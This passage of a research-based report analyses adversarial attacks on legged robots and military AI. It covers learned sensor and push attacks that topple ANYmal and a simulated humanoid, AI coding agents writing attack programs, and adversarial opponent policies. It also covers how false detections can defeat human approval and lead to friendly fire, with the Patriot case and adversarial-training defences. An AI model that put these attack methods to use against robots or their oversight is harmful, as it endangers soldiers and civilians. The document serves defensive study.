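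Within these limits, the adversary failed when it could alter only the commands, only the orientation or only the forces on the feet, but succeeded when it could alter any two or all three. A likely reason is that each disturbance reduces the robot's margin for error. A false tilt reading makes the policy lean the body, and a sudden sideways command then requires a step that the leaning body can't complete. A developer who tests each input separately could pass a robot that fails when two inputs are slightly wrong at once.

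Errors close to three degrees also occur without an attack. When the researchers compared ANYmal's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. They conclude that the risk of such failures in ordinary operation is "non-negligible". The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the error would have to follow a harmful pattern by chance while the commands also changed at the wrong moments. It is stronger evidence of the risk from sabotage, because an attacker who can shape the error doesn't need to make it larger than the errors the robot already tolerates. A size limit on the readings therefore wouldn't stop the attack.

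In further simulations near a staircase, the adversary turned the robot towards the edge of the stairs before tipping it over. On flat ground, it tipped the robot over without turning it first. Robots that use conventional control software instead of a neural network can be attacked too. Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot whose controller calculated each movement from a physical model of the body.

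### Repair by fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues then used the adversary to improve the competition policy. They continued training the policy in simulation, where a robot had a 5 per cent chance of facing the learned attack instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because a policy that faces the attack too often becomes overcautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. These failed at every limit tried, up to an orientation error of 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot, even while an operator added pushes. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy but recovered under the repaired one. Across four kinds of terrain, the repair changed the average error in following the commanded speed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

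This result is encouraging for defenders, but a failed search doesn't prove that no weakness exists. Shi and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that they will find every weakness, and each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack. They also did not attack the 208 ground-height readings, which they suspect are vulnerable too.

Their own experiments with the blind policy show that retraining against one kind of attack can leave a policy vulnerable to others. They first let the adversary push only towards one side and retrained the policy against those pushes. A new adversary that could push either way made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction that the retraining had left out.

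Domain randomisation, or training in simulation with randomly varied physics, noise and pushes, also gave partial protection. A simulated policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but learned pushes within the same limit still toppled it. Fine-tuning the policy on learned attacks further increased the force needed to topple it. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies this kind of training to the Unitree G1 humanoid.

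### Reading the robot's state and writing to its inputs

Shi and colleagues designed their method to test robots, so they gave the adversary far more access than an enemy would normally have. To use it, an enemy would first need a working copy of the walking policy to practise against in simulation, though not its internal parameters. During the attack, the enemy would have to both read the robot's joint angles, speed and tilt and change its orientation estimate and commands 50 times a second.

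The copy is probably the easiest of these requirements to meet, because the enemy can capture or buy a robot, or attack without a copy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of a robot, not necessarily his target, doing the task safely. He trains a substitute policy on the recordings and uses it to choose each false reading. Motor data of the kind the Unitree G1 sends to outside servers might serve as such recordings. The attacker still has to read the real robot's observations and overwrite them at every step.

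Doing that from outside is much harder. Sound aimed at a motion sensor might shift the tilt estimate, but it would give the attacker only crude control over the error and no view of the joint angles. The contest with the volunteers suggests that he could succeed without the joint angles, at least against a simple policy in simulation, but it gives no evidence that he could succeed without precise control of the disturbance.

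An intruder in the robot's software would have that control. Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assumed such access in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, where a simulated Unitree G1 had to walk 3 metres on flat ground. AI coding agents wrote attack programs that sent false messages over the robot's internal data service. Without a defence, the attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal in 30 of 40 runs, whereas it reached the goal in all eight runs without an attack. The 30 runs include attacks that used false positions and false commands as well as false tilt.

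One program raised the false tilt gradually. The defending program rejected any reading above 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees), but the robot still fell because the smaller, earlier false readings were accepted. When the defender lowered the limit to about 13 degrees, the robot completed two of three walks. A later attack kept its false rotation readings just below the defender's threshold. These errors are several times larger than those in the ANYmal study, so the results show that false motion readings can topple a simulated humanoid, but not how small the errors can be and still do so.

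The assumed access is plausible for commercial robots. Benaharon and colleagues cite a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2, made public in February 2026, that let an attacker on the same network install code on the robot without logging in. Nobody has reported the same flaw in Phantom.

An intruder with this much access may not need carefully designed false readings. Competing motor commands also made the same simulated G1 fall, and a real intruder might just switch the motors off. The main advantage of small false readings is that they leave less evidence. Owners are likely to investigate a robot that goes limp in the middle of a step, but a stumble on rubble looks like an ordinary accident, and they may send out the next robot with the same software.

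### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

An enemy soldier can't directly edit a robot's inputs, but if the robot's policy takes the position of an opponent's body as an input, he can change that input by moving. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether such movement is enough to defeat a policy that plays well against normal opponents.

The experiments used simulated humanoids in three games. In the first, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. In the second, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. The third is sumo wrestling, in which a player wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen. Each player receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

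Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a policy improves by competing with earlier versions of its opponent. They left these victim policies unchanged and trained a new opponent against each one, rewarding it only for winning. The new opponents had no access to the victims' internal parameters. Each opponent trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3 per cent of the victim's own training.

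The blocker trained this way never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. It won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. The winning goalkeepers also never stood up.

The runner might lose simply because it falls over at the sight of anything unfamiliar, or because the new blocker is good at getting in the way. To test the first explanation, Gleave and colleagues tried blockers that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. In the penalty game, however, such goalkeepers won between 30 and 50 per cent of the time, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the effect there.

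To test the second explanation, they "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's inputs with a fixed, typical starting position, so the runner played as if the blocker never moved.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to exploit the runner | 86% | At most 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the trained one. Hiding the trained blocker should have helped it if it had been winning by obstruction, so it must have been winning through what the runner saw. The activity inside the runner's network when it faced the trained blocker also differed clearly from its activity against normal opponents.

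The attack worked less well in sumo, because a wrestler that lies down loses at once. The attacking wrestlers knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling opponent. Kneeling won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two other victims, less than normal opponents did. The attack was even less effective with simulated four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the opponent controlling fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 with the four-legged body compared with 24 with the humanoid. That fits the argument about weighted sums at the start, but the two bodies also differ in how easily they fall over, which may matter more.

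Their main conclusion is that a policy can beat every opponent it has trained with and still have a serious weakness. Self-play training is based, roughly, on the assumption that a policy which beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. In this experiment, the masked runner beat the trained blocker, the trained blocker beat the normal runner, and the normal runner did better than the masked one against normal blockers, so the policies could not be ranked from worst to best. Researchers later used the same approach to beat Go programs that play better than any human.

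Retraining the runner against the blocker cut the blocker's wins to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, this time by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. They find this hopeful because the retraining seems to have protected the runner from attacks that rely on confusing it, forcing the opponent to interfere physically.

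Later methods have varied the attacker's goals and knowledge. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extension to contests in which one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the attack on the moments when a wrong action does the most harm. Its attacker changes only its own behaviour but can read the victim's observations, which a soldier facing a robot can't do.

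### Bystanders who stop a robot

A person may be able to cause a robot to make mistakes without competing against it. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a robot that had to carry two boxes to a cart while a human walked about on the other side of a road. Neither could cross the road, so the human's position didn't affect the task. The robot's input was only 12 numbers, including the exact positions of the robot, the human, the boxes and the cart, so errors in perception can't explain its mistakes.

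Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, and then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out. The attacks lowered a robot's average score by up to 126 per cent. The drop can exceed 100 per cent because the robot's score falls a little at every time step, so a robot that stands still can finish below zero.

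Some of the adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained on. The maximum score was 6, and one robot's average fell by 6.05 points when it faced a human trained on a different robot. Results varied widely between pairings of adversary and robot, so an enemy who practised on a substitute could not count on success. He would lose little by trying, though, since standing on the far side of a road takes little effort.

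The weakness came at least partly from narrow training, in which the random human chose each step at random and so covered little of the map. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, which covered much more of the map, and the effect disappeared. They do not make clear whether they also trained new adversaries against these robots. If they didn't, the test shows only that the old attacks stopped working. They also warn that covering all the relevant situations may be impossible in a more complicated setting, and a street with soldiers, civilians and vehicles is far more complicated than their test with two figures and two boxes.

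### From simulated bodies to real bipeds

Balance attacks should in principle be more dangerous to a biped than to ANYmal, because the 3-degree error that upset ANYmal is about the angle at which a humanoid with Phantom's proportions would tip over the edge of its foot.

The simulated evidence is mixed. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) searched for harmful errors in each joint's torque. The errors were limited to half the intended torque and stayed constant throughout a walk. Errors of 30 per cent or more badly disrupted a four-legged body called Ant, but the two-legged Humanoid walked as well as before at every setting. They suggest that Humanoid fell so often in training that it learned to avoid falling. They also suggest that torque errors may affect walking less when a body has fewer feet on the ground.

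*Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (2022) found the reverse with the same bodies. Small changes to the length or thickness of body parts hurt Humanoid more than Ant, and larger changes reduced Humanoid's score almost to zero. A biped can therefore be more or less robust than Ant, depending on what the attacker changes. Neither experiment used a sequence of changing errors, the method that made ANYmal fall, and neither body is a model of a real robot.

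Tests on bipedal robots support the idea that the size of a disturbance does not reliably predict its effect. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023), a real Digit humanoid lost its balance when a ram hit it from the front at 3.89 metres per second, but recovered from a hit at 4.23. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (2022), which covers the bipeds Rabbit, Cassie and Digit, describes a robot that survived the same combination of pushes 100 times when the sideways push came from the left, but fell in 5 of 10 trials when it came from the right. An attacker who knows when, or from which side, a robot is easiest to topple needs less force. No published figure appears to exist for the smallest sequence of tilt errors that would topple a real humanoid.

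An enemy close enough to push the robot has little reason to stay within the researchers' limits. A hundred newtons is a modest shove, and he could use a rope, a door or a vehicle instead. Learned pushes are therefore more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses than to an enemy. Small false sensor readings are a more realistic threat, but only from someone who has broken into the robot.

The results on strange opponents carry over less directly. Many walking policies have no input for another person's body, so a soldier cannot disrupt them by lying in a contorted position. The attack could work only on software that reacts to people, such as a planner that gives way to them, a VLA model that hands them things or a policy trained to fight. The robot would still have to estimate the person's pose from its cameras, and noise in that estimate might either weaken the attack or add further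 errors. The enemy would also need a good simulation of the robot to practise in. At 50 decisions a second, the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used would take more than four and a half days of continuous fighting with a real robot.

Robot boxing is the closest thing to a real contest so far. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained boxing policies for the Unitree G1 through a form of self-play and ran them on two real robots. In simulation, their policy won between 69 and 100 per cent of bouts against eight alternatives. A motion-capture system gave each real robot its opponent's position, so the robots did not have to find each other with their own cameras.

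Yin and colleagues do not report testing their finished policy against an opponent trained specifically to exploit it, the test that the simulated runner failed. In their evaluation, a bout ended as soon as any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground. If the training bouts ended the same way, the policy has had almost no training against an opponent who kneels or lies down and stays there, as a human opponent could.

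## How a false reading leads to mission failure or friendly fire

A wrong label or a false tilt reading causes harm only when the robot, or a person relying on it, acts on the error. Before an armed robot fires, its software detects something, follows it over several frames, decides whether it is a friend or an enemy and recommends a response, which a person then approves. No public account describes a humanoid going through all these steps, so the evidence comes from unmanned ground vehicles and from Patriot, an American air-defence system whose crews killed three airmen on their own side in 2003.

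### From a detection to a shot

A detector discards detections that fall below a confidence threshold, but a successful attack produces a false detection that scores above it. Better training data should reduce ordinary mistakes. The US Army trains its target-recognition software for drones on imagery from many environments so that it can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. It is less clear how much this helps against a pattern designed to deceive the software.

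Tracking software usually waits for a detection to recur before it reports an object. Suppose it requires three detections in five frames. If random errors cause a false detection in 1 per cent of frames, they will meet this requirement in about one five-frame window in 100,000. A pattern that fools the detector in 80 per cent of frames will meet it 94 per cent of the time. Tracking therefore filters out brief random errors much better than it filters out a lasting attack. It can also prolong an error, because many trackers keep an object's label while the object is briefly out of sight.

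The software then has to decide whose side the person is on. Few soldiers on foot carry anything like an aircraft's transponder, which answers a coded radio signal to identify the aircraft as friendly. A robot can compare what it sees with the positions that friendly units report, but this check fails if the robot is wrong about its own position. If the software accepts a match within 10 metres and false satellite signals have shifted the robot's estimate of its position by 20 metres, a friendly soldier will appear to be somewhere no friendly unit has reported. Labelling him "unknown" is the safest response, because the robot may fire on him if the software treats the lack of a match as evidence that he is an enemy.

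To cause friendly fire, an enemy also has to change how the robot perceives soldiers he doesn't control. He can't easily make them wear a pattern, though he might put one on a wall behind them. Corrupted position data, or a backdoor that responds to something on their standard uniform, would probably be more useful.

At the recommendation stage, a "hostile" label shown without a confidence score can hide weak evidence, because the operator sees the same label whether the score is 51 or 99 per cent. Showing the score would help with ordinary borderline cases but not with an attack that raises it.

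Engineers can also physically separate the software from the trigger. In 2019 the Army was developing ATLAS, an automated turret that would find targets and aim a 50-millimetre cannon. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the software would have no physical connection to the trigger, so no error or intruder in the software could have fired the gun. A humanoid holding an ordinary rifle lacks this separation, because the software that moves its fingers can also make them pull the trigger. The weapon would need its own lock that the robot's software could not open.

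### How approval worked at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four unmanned ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. They came from its RACER programme, which develops software for driving across rough country. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could look for enemy forces ahead of American troops.

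OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* gives the most detailed version of the Army's account. The operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and sent the vehicles to investigate. One drove up a hill while the others waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away.

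The vehicles moved, detected and tracked by themselves, and sent the operator an image of each detection, cropped from the vehicle's camera recording. The operator had to approve any attack. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Jason Gregory, a DARPA technical adviser, as saying that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

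This is a real safeguard, but its strength depends on what the crop shows. A close, sharp picture of a soldier in a familiar uniform may let the operator reject a false alarm. At longer range, the crop may show little detail. With the 640-pixel camera and 70-degree field of view from the earlier example, a man 1.75 metres tall would be 27 pixels high at 30 metres and 3 pixels high at 275 metres. The vehicles at Fort Knox probably had better cameras. A crop also removes the surroundings, such as a friendly vehicle parked beside the man or a strange poster that caused the error.

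A second viewpoint would be a better check. Three of the vehicles carried drones, which the Army said could take a closer look as well as attack. A pattern that works from the ground may fail from above, and an operator with both views can compare them.

The published accounts include no figures for correct detections, false alarms or response times, and no mention of any attempt to deceive the vehicles. The test therefore shows where the Army required human approval, but not how many errors that approval would stop. DARPA plans another test in December to collect soldiers' opinions.

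### A worked illustration

The number of wrongful approvals depends on three quantities:

*W* = *N* × *h* × (1 − *r*)

*N* is the number of times a day a robot sees friendly soldiers, *h* is the share of those sightings that the software labels hostile, and *r* is the share of those false alarms that the operator rejects. All values below are assumptions, because no army appears to have published measurements for ground robots. *N* is 200 throughout.

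| Situation | Called hostile | False alarms a day | Operator rejects | Wrongful approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.1% | 0.2 | 95% | 0.01 |
| Attack | 5% | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Attack, operator sees only a crop | 5% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Attack, operator is short of time | 5% | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Attack, crop only and short of time | 5% | 10 | 50% | 5 |

In normal operation, the operator wrongly approves a shot about once in 100 days. The attack raises this to once every two days, even though the operator is as careful as before. If the operator sees only a cropped image and has little time, it happens five times a day. To restore the original rate during the attack, the operator would have to reject 99.9 per cent of the false alarms, which would be hard for anyone.

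The illustration treats every sighting as independent, which is too simple. If the robot sees the same sentry 40 times, an operator who has recognised him once will probably recognise him again. A wrongful approval also doesn't always lead to a death, since the shot may miss or someone may cancel it.

The rejection rate would probably also change during an attack. Suppose the robot also reports 20 real enemies a day. Before the attack, about 1 in 100 hostile labels is false, so the operator has good reason to trust the software and little practice in doubting it. During the attack, a third are false. The operator would soon notice and might start to reject nearly every hostile label, including the correct ones. An attack that causes many false alarms could therefore make the robot useless without causing many wrongful shots. An enemy who wants friendly fire would do better to cause one or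 two false alarms when the operator is busy.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews made this kind of mistake during the invasion of Iraq, without any adversarial attack. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them automatically and shoots down those it identifies as threats. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American units, of which nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

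That figure is a share of shots, not of friendly aircraft tracked. Coalition aircraft were flying constantly and Iraqi missiles were rare, so the system may have misclassified only a tiny fraction of the friendly aircraft it tracked. When friends greatly outnumber enemies, even a system that rarely misidentifies a friend can fire a large share of its shots at friends. A robot patrolling near its own troops would have the same problem.

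The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found a failure at almost every link:

- **Classification.** Patriot identified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the known Iraqi threat.
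- **Identification.** The jet's transponder did not answer, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode.
- **Context.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.
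- **Decision.** The crew had about one minute. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British inquiry concluded that the jet's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it if the crew had waited. US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Both sets of findings can be true, since the British inquiry's criticisms included those procedures.

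On 2 April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that Patriots nearly shot down another F/A-18.

Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the problem and that warnings about it had not reached operator training. He cautions against blaming the crews too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. An army that discovers a pattern its robots misread could make the same mistake if the information stays with the engineers.

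The Tornado crew died even though people made the final decision to fire. Those people could not see the aircraft, only a radar symbol produced by the system that had made the error, and the missing transponder reply seemed to confirm the false reading. The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws lessons from the case for a newer air-defence system with similar automation.

### Whether human approval makes attacks manageable

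The case for human approval is that a person can often recognise an attack that has fooled the software and guide the system back to sensible behaviour, as Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum. A system with a person "in the loop" acts only with that person's approval, while one with a person "on the loop" acts unless the person intervenes.

Paul Scharre's remarks on autonomous weapons, published by the U.S. Army, partly support this. He acknowledges accidents with Patriot and the naval air-defence system Aegis, but points out that people could quickly regain control. Without supervision, the same fault could cause repeated wrongful shots until the weapon ran out of ammunition.

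Automation bias weakens this protection. Hawley defines it as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor the system poorly and accept its recommendations. The general who requested his study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review.

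The board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that include surprises they haven't been briefed on. For robot operators, trainers could mix false alarms with real ones during exercises and count how many false alarms the operators accept as real.

Speed is a separate problem, because even a sceptical operator needs time to check a target. During African Lion 2026, a military exercise in Morocco, an officer told CBS News (2026) that his team had made a targeting decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target, and that check may have been as careful as before if most of the time saved came from collecting and sorting data. If it came from shortening the check, the team gave up some protection.

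The Pentagon also wants each operator to supervise more machines. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes software meant to put one person in charge of many kinds of unmanned vehicle, backed by a competition worth up to $100 million. If ten robots each sent 12 detections an hour, the operator would have 30 seconds for each detection and no time for anything else.

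Some evidence suggests that operators can manage several machines. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports an Army Research Laboratory simulation in which 13 soldiers worked for two weeks with a mixed group of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft. Their subjective workload, or how hard the work felt, stayed stable as the missions became more complex. But this doesn't measure how many false targets the soldiers caught, and an operator who accepts every recommendation may find the work easy.

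Danks accepts that people sometimes have no time to examine the evidence, and that software running on a sensor may discard the original image before anyone sees it. The argument also doesn't cover cases where the image itself is misleading. People resist adversarial examples when they see an accurate picture that the software has misread, but if glare has hidden a uniform or an intruder has altered the image, the operator sees the same false evidence that the software received.

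A robot does have one advantage over a Patriot crew. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, so they could have died if they had waited. If a robot waits for a clearer view and the enemy fires first, the army may lose only a machine. Commanders could therefore accept robots that are slow to shoot, at least when no soldiers nearby depend on them for protection.

Human approval seems worth keeping, but a vague promise that a person makes the final decision is little evidence of safety. The operator needs information that the robot's recognition software did not produce, enough time to use it, and recent practice at refusing approval.

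### When the mission fails without a shot

Requiring an operator's approval for attacks gives almost no protection against the more ordinary ways to defeat a robot, because the approval doesn't cover the robot's movements. At Fort Knox the operator approved attacks but not each turn of the wheels. Nobody can approve each step of a humanoid whose walking policy acts 50 times a second.

Suppose a resupply run has five stages: leaving the base, following the route, entering a building, climbing the stairs and handing over the box. If the robot completes each stage 98 per cent of the time, it completes the run 90 per cent of the time. An enemy who halves its chances on the stairs cuts that figure to 45 per cent. He needs to attack only one stage, as long as he can prepare for it and the robot can't avoid it.

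Stairs are a good place for an attacker to make a humanoid fall. If the robot stumbles, it may still be able to continue the mission by catching itself with a quick step or getting up again. If it can do neither, it may damage its load and block the soldiers behind it. Someone then has to choose whether to recover it or leave it for the enemy to examine.

A sensible rule may cause a robot to freeze. The lead vehicle at Fort Knox stopped when it detected a possible target. If a humanoid follows the same rule, an enemy can halt it with a decoy. If an operator needs two minutes to check each false alarm, ten of them would leave the robot standing in the open for 20 minutes. The operator can tell it to carry on if the radio link works and the robot's own software doesn't stop it again.

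A wrong route can take longer to notice. If the robot's estimated position is wrong, the operator's map will show it on course, and only a landmark or another position source will reveal the mistake. The error can also cause friendly fire, because soldiers who don't expect a robot may shoot at it, and the robot may treat troops in an unexpected place as hostile.

A robot may also refuse a task because its software falsely reports a hazard, such as a person lying in an empty doorway. The operator can override the refusal, but after several false alarms may start overriding out of habit. The enemy can then more easily get the robot to ignore a real hazard. A unit may also leave the robot behind after repeated refusals, which may suit the enemy as well as destroying it.

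### Trust, blame and escalation

Any of these failures could also damage relations between allies or worsen a crisis. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, examines these wider effects. Its findings come from five scenarios involving military systems or critical infrastructure and are set out in RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*.

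RAND Europe found that British defence could lose credibility if allies and enemies merely believed its AI systems were vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It also found that people may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction or identify the attacker. Small armed groups can obtain the same methods as states, which increases the number of possible suspects. The most serious risk is that, where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems, an attack meant for one could accidentally affect the other.

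Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties rather than on whether AI was involved, though it agrees that speed and opaque software leave more room for miscalculation. By that reasoning, a robot that kills allied soldiers or civilians near a tense border might start a crisis, but one that falls down the stairs is unlikely to.

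A false reading can cause an international incident even when no robot is involved. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account doesn't attribute the error to an attack, but it suggests that several people can accept a wrong answer when it looks like intelligence.

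RAND Europe recommends sharing information about incidents with allies, reviewing serious ones, preparing fallback systems, and agreeing red lines and communication channels with rivals. The Tornado case shows why reviews matter and why they may come too late. The allies blamed each other at first, according to UPI, and the published summary of the British investigation came 14 months after the shootdown, even though investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder, witness statements and full American cooperation. Investigators of a robot's mistake would have less evidence if the robot had kept only the cropped image.

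## Adversarial training of recognition and vision-language-action models

A careful operator can reject some of a robot's false readings, and adversarial training aims to make the robot's networks produce fewer of them. It trains a network on the worst inputs an attacker can find instead of on random ones. Researchers have studied it in image classifiers for more than a decade and have applied it to vision-language-action (VLA) models since about 2025.

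### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss over a set of examples. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017:

minimise over *w*: average over *x* and *y* of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*( *f*(*x* + δ), *y* ) ]

Here *w* stands for the weights of the network *f*. The part in square brackets is the attack, written with the same symbols as the definition of an adversarial example. Training adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under the worst change within ε.

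Developers can't find the exact worst change for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within the bound. Suppose ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale and the attack takes ten steps of 2. The program first changes every pixel by a random amount of up to 8. At each step, it runs the picture through the network, works out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by 2 in that direction. If a pixel ends up more than 8 from its original value, the program moves it back to a difference of 8.

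For example, a random change of +3 moves a pixel from 120 to 123. If darkening the pixel always raises the loss, the attack lowers it to 121, 119, 117, 115, 113 and then 112, where it stays. After ten rounds, the program calculates the loss on the altered picture and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The next batch of pictures needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack adds another pair of passes for each attack step, so the whole training step takes about 11 times as much computation. Training OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 processors, and the same run with adversarial training would take about five months. Most developers of VLA defences therefore start from a trained model, and some retrain only its image encoder.

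### The price in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, tests every submitted network against the same set of strong attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as "truck" and "dog", with ε set to 8. The leaderboard's ordinarily trained network correctly classifies 94.8 per cent of unaltered pictures but none under attack. A network that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues submitted in 2024, the best at the time, correctly classifies 93.7 per cent of unaltered pictures (its clean accuracy) and 73.7 per cent under attack (its robust accuracy).

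Raising accuracy from zero to 73.7 per cent is a large improvement, but the network still gets more than a quarter of these simple pictures wrong under changes that people barely notice. It also makes at least six times as many mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures as the best ordinarily trained networks, which score above 99 per cent.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues explained in 2018 how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose a detector can recognise a person by the outline of the head and shoulders, which is right 95 per cent of the time. It can also use thousands of faint texture cues, which are almost useless individually but right 99.9 per cent of the time when combined. An attacker can reverse all the texture cues without exceeding ε but cannot change the outline within that limit. After ordinary training, the detector relies on the texture cues and scores 99.9 per cent on unaltered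 images but close to zero under attack. Adversarial training makes it rely on the outline instead, so it scores 95 per cent with or without an attack.

Researchers dispute whether real pictures force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that pictures of different classes in several standard collections were much farther apart than the usual ε, so a network could in principle have both. Hardened networks have also lost less clean accuracy as developers have trained them on more data, but a military buyer today would still have to accept some loss.

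### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained against tiny changes to every pixel has not been trained on patches, which change a few pixels by a large amount. In the linear detector from the first section, suppose training has reduced each of the 10,000 weights from 0.01 to 0.003 while the man in the doorway still scores 0.6. A change of 0.01 to every input now lowers his score by only 0.3, and the detector still finds him. But a patch that changes 500 inputs by 0.5 each lowers the score by 0.75, and the detector misses him.

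Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found the same weakness in real networks in 2019. PGD training gave very limited protection against physical attacks such as patterned spectacle frames and stickers on road signs. They got better results by training on images in which an optimised rectangle covered part of the scene. Developers who expect patch attacks therefore need to include such images in training.

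A network can also learn to resist only the attack it trains against. To save time, some developers replace the ten small attack steps with one large one. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that this can work almost as well, but that the network sometimes loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks within a single pass through the training data. Its score against the one-step attack stays high, so a developer who tests only with that attack would miss the failure. The network has learned to make the gradient misleading at the point where the one-step attack calculates it, and an attacker who takes several steps can get round that.

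Long adversarial training can also make a network worse on attacked pictures it has never seen, even as it keeps improving on the ones it trains on. Developers usually stop training early to limit this.

### Retraining the image encoder of a VLA model

Xu and colleagues designed a defence against their own embedding disruption patch, which scrambles what a VLA model's image encoder produces. It retrains the encoder and leaves the rest of the model alone:

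minimise over *E*: average over *v* of α ‖*E*(*v*) − *E*₀(*v*)‖² + (1 − α) ‖*E*(*v*′) − *E*₀(*v*)‖²

*E*₀ is the original encoder, *E* is the new one, and *v* and *v*′ are again the camera image without and with the patch. The first term keeps the new encoder's output for the unpatched image close to the original encoder's output for that image. The second pulls the new encoder's output for the patched image towards that same original output. Xu and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight.

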